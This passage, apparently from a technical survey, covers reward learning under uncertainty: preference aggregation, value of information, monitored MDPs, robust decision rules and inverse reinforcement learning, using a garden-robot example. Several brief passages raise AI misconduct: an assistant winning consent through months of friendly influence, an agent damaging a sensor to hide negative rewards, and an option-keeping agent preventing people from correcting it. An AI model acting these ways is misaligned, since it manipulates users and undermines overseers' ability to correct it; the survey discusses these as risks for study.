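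Developers usually fit one reward model to judgements from many people. According to a result that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which each option gets points for its place in each person's ranking. Someone who barely minds an option therefore counts as much as someone who minds it a great deal. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of demeaning image, the model learns to allow it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could give more weight to the people most affected, or give a veto to some people, such as authors whose copyrighted work a system might reproduce.

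### The specification trap

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) combines several of these objections into one argument against fixed specifications of value, including learned reward models, written principles and assistance games. One of its three parts is David Hume's point that facts alone do not establish what ought to be done. Someone may pick answer A over answer B on principle, on a whim or through a misunderstanding, and the record of the choice is the same in each case. Another is Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure.

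The third part, which Spizzirri calls the extended frame problem, is that a capable system changes the world its values were written for. For example, designers may train an assistant to get a user's consent, which they define as her explicit approval. After months of friendly conversation, she approves things she would once have refused. The assistant still has her approval, but the designers' definition leaves open whether approval won this way counts.

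Spizzirri argues that the known remedies undermine one another. A designer can represent conflicting values as separate objectives, but the meaning of those objectives shifts as the system operates. To act, the system must also pick one option, which requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision every time.

On this account, a specification becomes a trap when it stops updating from the process it governs. In an assistance game, the robot keeps learning about θ, but the set of possible reward functions and the model of the human stay fixed, so the robot cannot learn about anything they leave out, such as the hedgehog under the flowerbed. Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward also keeps changing, but always towards higher reported satisfaction, which the friendly assistant could raise the same way it won approval.

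The argument gives weaker support for an alternative. Spizzirri favours systems whose values develop through continuing interaction, but leaves open whether anyone can build them. Such a system would also have to pick one option when it acts. He accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision, and he does not claim to have proved that every closed approach must fail. The argument also relies heavily on Berlin's view, which is influential but disputed.

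### What the two camps can reply

Russell can reply that his side raised several of these problems first. He lists changing preferences and the need to combine different people's preferences among the difficulties for his own model. Fickinger and colleagues extended assistance games to several people in 2020. Their extension gives a machine a way to learn what each person wants, but it doesn't supply a way to compare Ana's points with Ben's.

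A defender of given rewards can reply that a designer has to choose something to optimise, whatever philosophers conclude about values. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen how to score whole trajectories, including changes in a person's preferences, an ordinary MDP can represent that choice exactly. Its state contains the full history, and it gives the entire reward at the end. This supports the defender, because a single reward function can then express a decision to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, provided the state distinguishes the two cases.

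That function would record the designer's decision about Bob and Diana, and neither of them may ever have had it in mind. This is a bigger problem for Russell than for the standard formulation, which never required the reward to be a fact about the user. Even in the standard formulation, though, a designer who writes a fixed reward may not notice that she has made such a decision. Russell's machine is supposed to find its objective in human preferences, with behaviour as the ultimate evidence. But Bob and Diana can behave identically in every respect that the model records, and the machine could not then tell them apart by observing more of the same kind of behaviour.

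His best response is to consider more evidence, including people's views about which influences on them are acceptable. Bob might say in advance that he never wants to be converted, while Diana might ask for the nudges. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot represent such views directly, and they suggest extending it so that a reward function can also assign a value to a change from one reward function to another. This would help where a person's earlier and later selves agree about the change, but original and converted Bob would probably disagree about the conversion too.

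## When uncertainty about the reward changes the best action

Suppose a person has one fixed reward function and a machine that serves her does not know it. If the machine can get no more evidence about the reward function, it maximizes its expected return by averaging the possible reward functions and acting as if the average were the true one. The uncertainty matters when the machine can still learn more about the reward function before it has to choose, or when its designers want protection against bad cases rather than the best result on average.

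### Averaging the possible rewards

The proof starts by counting visits. For a policy π, let fπ(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted:

fπ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a | π)

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, call this the visitation frequency. The expected return is the sum of fπ(s, a) · R(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in the reward function. For example, on the short route through the garden, the robot takes two steps and crosses the flowerbed once, so its return is −2 − c.

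Now let the reward function be R_θ with probability b(θ). The expected return of π is

Σ_θ b(θ) Σ fπ(s, a) R_θ(s, a) = Σ fπ(s, a) Σ_θ b(θ) R_θ(s, a) = Σ fπ(s, a) R̄(s, a)

where R̄ is the mean reward function and the sums without a subscript run over states and actions. Every policy therefore has the same expected return as it would in an ordinary MDP with reward R̄, and the same policies are optimal.

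Suppose c is 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The mean penalty is 3, which gives the short route an expected return of −5. The long route has an expected return of −6, so the robot should take the short route.

The proof moves fπ outside the sum over θ, which is valid only if fπ is the same for every θ. The starting state and the transitions therefore must not depend on θ. Nothing the agent observes may depend on θ either, because the agent could then act differently for different θ. For example, owners who care about their flowers might put up a low fence that makes the robot turn aside. The robot then crosses only when c is 0 and never incurs the penalty, but a calculation with the mean reward still subtracts 3 for each crossing.

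The candidate reward functions also need a common scale, as Ana's and Ben's did, even though there is only one owner here. If we double all the rewards in the case c = 10 and leave the other case alone, the short route averages −8.6 and the long route −7.8, so the robot takes the long route. To set a common scale, the designer has to keep some reward the same in every case, such as the −1 for each step.

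Russell accepts this result but says that it fails once the machine can acquire more evidence about the true objective.

### The value of asking

Let the robot ask the owner before it sets off, at a cost of 1, and suppose she answers truthfully. With probability 0.7 she doesn't mind, and the robot takes the short route for −2. With probability 0.3 she does, and it takes the long route for −6. The expected return is

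0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × (−6) − 1 = −4.2

which is better than −5. In the averaged problem every crossing costs exactly 3, so there is nothing to ask about and the question would waste 1. The average gives the right value for each route but the wrong value for the question.

If asking carried no penalty, the expected return would be −3.2, which is 1.8 higher than without asking. Decision theorists call this difference the value of perfect information. The robot should ask whenever the penalty for asking is less than 1.8.

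More generally, if p is the probability that c = 10, the answer is worth 6p when p is at most 0.4 and 4(1 − p) when p is higher. Its value is greatest, at 2.4, when p is 0.4 and the two routes are equally good on average. If asking reduces the reward by 1, the robot should ask only when p is between about 0.17 and 0.75, because outside that range the answer is worth less than 1.

A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the robot does. If c were either 0 or 3, the robot would take the short route whatever the owner said, so her answer would be worth nothing. An unreliable answer is also worth less. If the owner gives the right answer only 80% of the time, the value of asking falls from 1.8 to 0.88, and a question that carries a penalty of 1 is no longer worthwhile. If the robot has 100 parcels to deliver, however, one truthful answer is worth 180.

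### Paying to see the reward

In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study agents that observe a reward only if they incur a fixed query cost. At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to observe the resulting reward. It tries to maximise the total reward, including rewards it doesn't observe, minus the total query cost. In a clinical trial, for instance, the reward might be a patient's outcome, which doctors can measure only with an expensive test.

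In the bandit version, the best strategy is to pay to look for a while and then stop for good. If the agent doesn't look now, it will know no more at the next step and have less time to use anything it learns, so looking can only become less worthwhile.

A query cost also increases the loss incurred while learning. In the worst case, the total loss compared with always pulling the best arm grows like n^(1/2) over n pulls in an ordinary bandit, and like n^(2/3) with a query cost. For a million pulls, ignoring constant factors, that is 1,000 versus 10,000. The difference comes from arms that are nearly equal. Testing the slightly worse arm loses very little reward in an ordinary bandit, but here the agent incurs the full query cost each time it observes a reward.

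An agent that considers only the next observation will stop querying too early, because one more observation rarely changes which arm looks best. An exact calculation must track about n^(2K) states for K arms with two possible payouts and n pulls, or 10¹² for two arms and 1,000 pulls. In a simpler rule proposed by Krueger and colleagues, the agent estimates how many observations it would take to change which arm it prefers, multiplies that by the query cost, and queries only if the result is less than some multiple of the loss it expects from committing now. In their simulations, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it performed more consistently across high and moderate query costs.

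In an MDP, the agent can also ignore rewards that no decision depends on. Every chess game starts from the same position, so the agent has no reason to ask about that position's reward. Likewise, the garden robot should ask about the flowerbed but not about the doorstep, which it reaches on either route. The agent can also learn where its actions lead without asking, and sometimes it should do that first to choose better questions.

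Krueger and colleagues tested this in a corridor that forks at the far end, where only the last two states affect the choice. Algorithms that estimated the value of information separately for each state did best there, because they did not query the corridor. But in a simple chain of ten states, these algorithms queried too often and did worse than methods that used simulations to choose how often to query. When the penalty for each query was high, an agent that never queried did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and the agent's optimistic prior, and they warn against treating the experiments as a rigorous test.

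The position of the fork also matters. In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) describe an environment that forks at the start. Every later reward is then relevant to the first choice, so the agent should query everywhere.

### When the agent has to find its supervisor

In active reinforcement learning, an agent can observe its reward at any step by accepting a penalty. A household robot may instead have to wait for its owner to come home, or work in a room with a working sensor, before it can observe its reward. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the monitored MDP for such cases. The monitor, which determines what the robot observes of its reward, has its own states and transitions. The robot's actions can affect these, so it has to plan how to get feedback as well as how to do its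 chores.

The agent's goal still includes the rewards it doesn't see, so the robot should not conclude that its actions don't affect its reward when nobody is watching, and it gains nothing by damaging a sensor to avoid seeing negative rewards.

A common method of exploration is optimism, in which the agent assumes an action is highly rewarding until it has tried it. This can fail when rewards are hidden. In an example from *Beyond Optimism*, a small coin lies near the agent and a large one further away, and the agent can see what a coin is worth only after it presses a button. An optimistic agent gives both coins the same high value, so it collects the nearer one. It doesn't see the coin's value, so it learns nothing and does the same next time. To find the better policy, it first has to press the button, which earns no reward.

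Kazemipour and colleagues deal with this by alternating between two kinds of run. In the first, the agent tries only to observe rewards it has not yet observed. In the second, it tries to earn as much as possible, adding a bonus to its estimates for actions it has tried only a few times but assigning the lowest possible value to any reward it has never observed. Without the first kind of run, this pessimism would keep the agent away from rewards that are merely hard to observe.

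The agent provably spends only a limited number of steps following a policy noticeably worse than the best worst-case policy. This limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward, so a monitor that works 5% of the time raises the limit twentyfold compared with one that always works. The algorithm beat the previous best method on 43 of 48 benchmark problems and matched it on the other five.

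In one of the main tests, the agent learned to avoid cells whose rewards it could never see. Those hidden rewards were −10, the lowest in the environment, so the pessimistic assumption happened to be true. The test therefore could not measure how much reward the agent would lose by avoiding harmless cells.

### Keeping options open

A machine that cannot ask what the reward function is may still expect someone to tell it later. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gives the example of an empty restaurant. The cooks don't know what the first customer will order, so they prepare for a range of dishes.

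In Turner and colleagues' model, the human reveals the true reward function at a random time that doesn't depend on what the agent does, and the agent learns nothing about it until then. They prove that the expected return combines the mean reward the agent collects while it waits with the return it can expect afterwards. The second part depends on how well the agent's state at the time of the reveal suits the reward functions it might be given.

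If the human reveals the reward with probability p at each step, the best policy for the waiting period is the optimal policy of an ordinary MDP with discount factor (1 − p)γ and reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V∗_R(s)]

Here E averages over the possible reward functions, and V∗_R(s) is the best return from state s once the agent knows that the reward function is R. The first term repeats the averaging result. The second favours states from which the agent could do well under many reward functions. The problem is an ordinary MDP, so it is much easier to solve than a general POMDP.

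Suppose the robot can dig up the tulips, which nobody can undo. With probability 0.7 the owner wants them gone, and digging is worth 10. Otherwise she wants to keep them, and digging is worth −10. On average digging is worth 4, so a robot that expects no further news should dig. Now suppose that each day of waiting costs 1, and that each day the owner says what she wants with probability p. If the robot waits for her, it can expect

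0.7 × 10 − 1/p = 7 − 1/p

Waiting is better than digging at once if p is above one third. Below that, the answer comes too late to be worth the delay. Turner and colleagues likewise prove that as the expected wait grows without limit, the agent can do no better than maximise the mean reward.

The assumption that the agent cannot affect when the human speaks is important. Turner and colleagues warn that, outside the model, an agent that keeps its own options open might prevent people from correcting it or wander so far away that they can no longer easily reach it.

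### Guarding against the worst case

The averaging result assumes that the designer trusts the prior and cares only about expected return. A designer who rejects either assumption can use other decision rules, which can change the best action even when no more evidence will arrive.

| | Return if c = 0 | Return if c = 10 | Regret if c = 0 | Regret if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | −2 | −12 | 0 | 6 |
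| Long route | −6 | −6 | 4 | 0 |

A maximin robot chooses the policy whose worst return is highest. The worst return is −12 on the short route and −6 on the long one, so the robot takes the long route.

Maximin needs a list of possible reward functions but no probabilities, so it is useful when nobody can justify a prior. It is too cautious when the worst case is very unlikely. If c were 10 for one owner in a million, the robot would still go around and lose 4 with nearly every owner.

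Maximin can also give up a lot to avoid a small loss. Suppose the long path is closed, and turning back with the parcel undelivered gives a return of −11. The worst return from crossing is −12, so a maximin robot turns back. Compared with crossing, this gains 1 if the owner cares about her flowers and loses 9 if she doesn't.

Minimax regret avoids this mistake. The regret of a policy under a given reward function is the difference between its return and the best return available under that function. Regan and Boutilier choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all the possible reward functions. When the path is closed, the maximum regret is 1 for crossing and 9 for turning back, so the robot crosses. When the path is open, the maximum regret is 6 for the short route and 4 for the long one, so the robot goes around.

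The result changes if the robot can choose at random. If it takes the short route with probability x, its expected regret is 4(1 − x) when c = 0 and 6x when c = 10. The larger of these is minimized at x = 0.4, where both equal 2.4. Because regret measures what the robot loses by not knowing c, 2.4 is also the most the owner's answer could be worth under any prior.

The figure of 2.4 is an average over the robot's random choices. If the owner has c = 10, the robot still crushes her flowers in 40% of deliveries, which may be tolerable if they grow back but not if the damage is permanent.

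Minimax regret gives a guarantee for every reward function on the list. If a policy's largest regret is 4, no other policy does better by more than 4 under any of them. But the rule ignores probabilities, so it is too cautious when an unlikely reward function would produce a large regret. Even if c = 10 for only one owner in a million, a robot that has to choose one route still takes the long one.

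### Asking only what affects the choice

Regan and Boutilier use regret mainly to choose which questions to ask a person about the rewards. People find it hard to put exact numbers on their preferences, so the program asks yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?" Each answer raises the lower bound or lowers the upper bound on one reward. The program then recalculates the minimax-regret policy and uses the result to pick another question that could reduce the regret. It can stop when the largest remaining regret is small enough.

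Suppose c is known only to be between 0 and 10, and the program queries whether it is at least 5. If the answer is yes, the long route is best for every remaining value and the regret is zero. If the answer is no, the robot takes the short route, and its regret is at most 1. One query therefore reduces the largest regret from 4 to at most 1, although c is still known only to within a range of 5. If the query had instead been whether c is at least 4, the value at which the two routes are equally good, either answer would have reduced the regret to zero.

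Regan and Boutilier's program can query the reward for any state and action, so it can learn about the reward for crossing the flowerbed without crossing it. The agents in active reinforcement learning and monitored MDPs can observe only the reward for what they are currently doing.

The main difficulty with minimax regret is computing it. Maximin can be solved one step at a time, working backwards, as in value iteration. For regret, the worst-case reward function must stay the same for the whole run, so the steps can't be solved separately. Regan and Boutilier start with a few possible reward functions and find the policy with the smallest regret for those. They then search for the reward function that makes this policy look worst, add it to the list, and repeat until the search finds nothing worse. This usually takes few rounds, but each search is slow because it needs a yes-or-no variable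 for every combination of state and action. Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009 that finding a minimax-regret policy when the rewards are uncertain is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

### Between the average and the worst case

Some designers have a prior they partly trust but still want protection against its worst cases. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), by Brown and colleagues, combines the two aims by maximising

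λ · (expected return) + (1 − λ) · CVaR

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst cases. The designer picks what fraction of cases to include and the weight λ. When λ is 1, the rule reduces to averaging. When λ is 0 and the fraction is very small, it approaches maximin.

In the garden, with c = 10 at probability 0.3, the worst half of the cases for the short route consists of the 0.3 in which the return is −12 and another 0.2 in which it is −2, so the CVaR is −8. The short route's expected return is −5. The long route's CVaR and expected return are both −6. The robot therefore takes the short route if λ is above two thirds and the long route if it is below.

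Brown and colleagues report that the method performs better overall than earlier maximin and risk-neutral methods. The method needs a probability distribution over reward functions, which the program can infer from demonstrations. A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), extends it to continuous states and actions and to environments whose transitions are unknown. The paper reports the benefit when a few demonstrations leave the reward very uncertain.

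The designer has to choose the weight and the fraction, because the evidence doesn't determine either one. These choices set how much average return to give up for safety. If the prior is accurate and the rewards already reflect how bad each outcome is, the rule is too cautious because it counts the bad cases twice.

In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested a similar rule on a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering a wet one, but it sees its rewards only in the left half of the room. A neural network trained on the left half predicted the rewards in the right half well enough for the robot to water the plants there too. A strict worst-case rule would have kept the robot out of the right half.

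When cacti were added to the right half only, the robot watered them about as often as the plants, even though watering a cactus reduces the reward by 1. The robot had no evidence about cacti, and the network's prediction was wrong.

In another test, the robot could see the rewards for both plants and cacti in the left half, but the right half also contained unfamiliar plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points, so that disagreement among them would show where there was little evidence. To improve the policy, the program repeatedly drew ten models and used the average of the worst five.

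With a single reward model, the robot watered one unfamiliar type of plant 4.0 times per run, nearly as often as the ordinary plants in that half. The cautious policy reduced this to about 0.8 times per run and watered the ordinary plants 17% more often. Using only the worst model of the ten made little further difference for that type.

The 4.0 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 8.0. The baseline for these figures was also a single model, not a plain average of many, so some of the improvement may come from having more models rather than from caution. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that having more models is why the ordinary plants got more water. If the unfamiliar plants had needed watering, the cautious robot would have left most of them unwatered.

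## Whether a reward function can be inferred from behaviour

In the garden examples so far, the owner could tell the robot whether she cared about her flowers. But often she is busy or out, or has preferences she has never put into words, and the robot has to learn them from her behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Good IRL methods exist, but each must assume something about how people turn preferences into actions, and a wrong assumption can produce a wrong reward function.

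### Which rewards fit a policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with the easiest case, in which the learner knows how the environment works and also knows the expert's whole policy, which is optimal. They worked out which reward functions make that policy optimal. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. Let r be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P∗ be the table of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and Pₐ the table for some other action a. The values of the states under the expert's policy are then

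v = r + γP∗v, which gives v = (I − γP∗)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, no other action leads to next states with a higher expected value:

(P∗ − Pₐ)(I − γP∗)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a

A reward of zero in every state always meets this condition, because both sides are then zero. Any other constant reward also meets it. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that no experiment can rule these rewards out. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with strong preferences.

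In the garden, suppose the robot knows that each step has a reward of −1 and sees the owner take the long route. That route is optimal if −6 is at least −2 − c, so the robot learns only that the penalty c is at least 4 and can't tell whether it is 5 or 500.

Ng and Russell pick one answer with a linear programme, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. The programme looks for rewards that make the expert's action beat the next-best action by as much as possible, and subtracts a penalty for large rewards:

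maximise Σₛ (value after the expert's action − value after the next-best action) − λ Σₛ |r(s)|

The analyst also caps the size of each reward, because otherwise scaling up every reward would increase the margin without limit. The weight λ favours rewards that are zero in most states. In a simplified garden version, where the step reward stays at −1, the margin is c − 4 and the penalty is λc. The programme chooses the largest c that the cap allows if λ is below 1, and c = 4 if λ is above 1. The analyst's settings therefore determine which of the values consistent with the owner's behaviour the programme returns.

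Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 256 cells in which moves did not always go as intended. It took 1.65 seconds, and the best policy under the recovered rewards matched the best policy under the true rewards in 94% of cells. The recovered rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match up to scale and random rewards would score about 0. Zhu and colleagues also warn that if the expert pursues a series of conflicting subgoals, the only reward that fits may be zero. To avoid this, they split the demonstration into segments and fit a separate reward to each.

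### Matching the expert without finding the reward

The widest-margin method in Kochenderfer and colleagues' textbook comes from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They showed that a learner can do as well as the expert without recovering the expert's reward. The reward is again a weighted sum of known features, so a policy's expected return is w·μ, where w lists the weights and μ the expected feature totals. If the learner's totals are within ε of the expert's, then

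|w·μ(learner) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

for every w of length at most 1. The true weights are among these, so the learner performs nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, even though nobody knows what that standard is. The number of demonstrations that guarantees this depends on the number of features and not on the number of states.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, on a motorway where the car was faster than all the other traffic. One style avoided collisions and preferred the right-hand lane, and another hit as many cars as possible. The program learned the style in every case. In the collision-seeking style, the demonstrator was in a collision about 12% of the time and the learned policy about 13%. The learned weight on collisions was −0.08 for the careful style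 and +0.23 for the collision-seeking one.

Abbeel and Ng had no true reward to score the learned drivers against, so they chose each one from a set of candidates by inspection and judged it by eye. They note that the weights mostly make sense, though the theory guarantees nothing about them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that matching the feature totals is enough for imitation but does not determine the weights, and that IRL methods differ in how they choose among the weights that remain possible.

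Considering what the expert could have done but didn't can narrow down the possible reward functions. The textbook method gave the garden robot weights under which the owner enjoyed long walks. If she were free to wander as long as she liked, a positive reward per step would keep her in the garden forever, so the fact that she reaches her door is evidence that she doesn't value walking for its own sake. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has a grid example in which the same reasoning excludes all positive weights.

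### Allowing for mistakes

Suppose the owner takes the long route on nine mornings and the short route on the tenth. The only penalty that makes both choices optimal is 4, which would give her no reason to favour either route. The more natural explanation is that she minds about the flowers and was careless once.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this by assuming that better actions are more probable:

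P(a | s, R) = exp(α · Q∗(s, a, R)) / Z

Here Q∗(s, a, R) is the best return available after taking action a in state s when the reward function is R, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Researchers call a person who behaves this way Boltzmann-rational. The number α measures how reliably she picks good actions. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows she approaches perfect choice. The learner starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it by Bayes' rule, multiplying in one such probability for each action it sees:

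P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) · Πᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)

The result is a distribution over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's linear programme returns the most probable reward function under a particular prior that concentrates on rewards near zero. The penalty for large rewards, which Ng and Russell had presented as a natural heuristic, was therefore a prior.

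The Bayesian method estimated the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and led to better policies in tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect simulated experts. But it is slow, because it explores the possible reward functions by a random walk and has to keep checking which policy is optimal for each one. Researchers are still working on faster versions, such as the ValueWalk sampler in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

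Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the exponential rule to whole routes:

P(ζ | w) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z(w)

The symbol ζ stands for a route and f(ζ) for its feature totals. This is the formula behind the maximum entropy method in Kochenderfer and colleagues' textbook. To fit the weights, the program repeatedly moves them in the direction

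(average totals in the demonstrations) − (expected totals under the model)

If the model crosses flowerbeds more often than the owner does, the program lowers the weight on crossing. It stops when the model's totals match the owner's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too.

Scoring whole routes changes the predicted probabilities when routes branch more than once. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them share their first turn. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that applies the exponential rule at each junction gives one half to the route that branches off alone and one quarter to each of the others.

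They tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, described by 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, each model predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their start and end points.

| Model | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
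|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Widest margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Exponential rule at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum entropy model predicted best, though not by a wide margin. The test measured how well each model predicted routes, which is easier than finding out what the drivers wanted. A driver who avoids left turns because her passengers complain leaves the same GPS trace as one who dislikes left turns herself.

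### A walk around the flowerbed

Suppose, as before, that the robot gives probability 0.30 to c = 10 and 0.70 to c = 0. One morning it sees the owner walk to the door by the long route. If she is Boltzmann-rational with α = 0.5, the probability of that choice is

P(long | c = 10) = e^(−6α) / (e^(−6α) + e^(−12α)) = 1 / (1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.95

P(long | c = 0) = e^(−6α) / (e^(−6α) + e^(−2α)) = 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12

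and Bayes' rule gives

P(c = 10 | long) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.12) ≈ 0.77

The expected penalty for crossing rises from 3 to about 7.7. Since this is above 4, the robot now goes around the bed too. If the owner were less reliable, the robot would learn much less from the same walk.

| Rationality, α | P(long route) if c = 10 | P(long route) if c = 0 | P(c = 10) after one long walk | What the robot does |
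|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | crosses |
| 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.35 | crosses |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.77 | goes around |

At α = 0.05 the expected penalty is about 3.5, so the short route still has a higher expected return (−5.5) than the long route (−6). If she takes the long route again the next morning, the probability rises to 0.41 and the robot switches to the long route.

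Mistakes can also make behaviour more informative. An owner who never makes mistakes takes the long route every time for any c above 4, so her choices don't distinguish between those values. A Boltzmann-rational owner takes it with log-odds α(c − 4), so above 4 she makes fewer mistakes as c increases. With α = 0.5 and c = 10, she takes the long route on 95% of mornings, and a robot that knew α could recover c from that frequency.

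If the robot doesn't know α, the same frequency also fits an owner with α = 0.05 and c = 64. A different garden can help tell the two explanations apart. If the way around is 8 steps longer instead of 4, the first owner takes it 73% of the time and the second takes it 94% of the time.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Some ambiguity remains even when the robot knows exactly how the owner makes choices. Suppose she doesn't care about broken flowers but hates mud at her front door. The penalty of 10 then applies to stepping from the bed to the door, not to stepping into the bed.

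| What the owner minds | Reward for stepping into the bed | Reward for stepping from the bed to the door | Return, short route | Return, long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken flowers | −11 | −1 | −12 | −6 |
| Mud at the door | −1 | −11 | −12 | −6 |

Both routes have the same return in either case, so the two owners behave identically and even make mistakes equally often. The second reward function is a shaped version of the first. In potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999, one gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

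R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is 10 in the flowerbed and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 1. When we add up the rewards along a route, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential is zero where the run ends, every route's return changes by −Φ(start). This change is the same for all routes from the same start, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

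According to Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. They work out which reward functions remain possible given different kinds of evidence, including demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories, and then consider which differences between them matter for what the learner will do with the reward. A robot carrying parcels through this same garden doesn't need to know whether its owner minds mud or broken flowers, but a robot choosing where to plant new flowers does.

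Changing the environment can distinguish between the two reward functions. Suppose there is a bench in the middle of the flowerbed where the owner may leave the parcel instead of taking it to the door. If she minds broken flowers, going to the bench has a return of −11, so she will usually still take the long route, which has a return of −6. If she minds mud at the door, going to the bench has a return of −1, so she will usually go there.

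Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general result of this kind under entropy regularisation, where the person gains something from varying her actions and therefore chooses by an exponential rule. An observer can recover her reward up to a constant by seeing her act on it in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are too similar if some other reward function is a shaped version of the true one in both.

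Discounting helps because it changes how much the timing of a penalty matters. In the original garden, broken flowers are penalised on the first step and mud on the second. With a discount factor of 0.5, the short route would be worth −11.5 to an owner who minds broken flowers and −6.5 to one who minds mud, compared with about −2 for the long route. With α = 0.5, the owner who minds broken flowers would take the short route on about 1% of mornings, and the one who minds mud on about 9%. However, moving a bench is much easier than making someone more impatient, so the result about environments is probably more useful.

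The theorem also requires the reward to stay the same across environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the setting as two experts in different environments who share one reward function. If Ana and Ben wanted different things from their gardens, an observer who watched both and assumed they wanted the same thing would recover a reward function that belonged to neither. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that, when the reward does stay the same, a learned reward can transfer to new environments without being fully recovered, if the transition tables of the original environments are linearly independent.

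### When the model of the person is wrong

A wrong model of the person can eliminate the true reward function from the candidates, which shaping does not do, and more data can make the error worse. Suppose the owner has c = 10 but is easily distracted, with α = 0.05, and the robot assumes α = 0.5. Over 100 mornings she takes the long route about 57 times.

With the correct α, the robot would raise the probability of c = 10 from 0.30 to 0.88. With the wrong α, it lowers that probability to 0.0003, because it expects the owner to be reliable and so considers it very unlikely that she would cross her flowers 43 times if she cared about them. It instead treats the 57 long walks as mistakes by someone who doesn't care, which is also improbable under its assumptions, but less so.

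The problem arises partly because the robot considers only two values of c. If it considered every value, it would settle on c = 4.6, because at α = 0.5 that value predicts the long route 57% of the time. It would then correctly go around this bed. But where the way around is 5 steps longer, it would cross the bed, while the owner, choosing carefully, would go around.

A single wrong number is a mild error, because the owner's mistakes are still random. Psychologists have found that people also make systematic ones. Perhaps the owner always leaves late, cuts across the bed, and regrets it every evening. The robot with α = 0.5 takes each crossing as strong evidence that she doesn't mind. The first crossing alone cuts the probability it assigns to c = 10 from 0.30 to 0.02.

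Some researchers include such habits in the model. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which people give too much weight to whatever is immediate. This works if the person has one of the biases in the model. People also forget things and act on false beliefs. If an owner walks around the flower bed because she wrongly thinks it contains a wasps' nest, the robot can't learn from this what she thinks of tulips.

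### Preferences and irrationality

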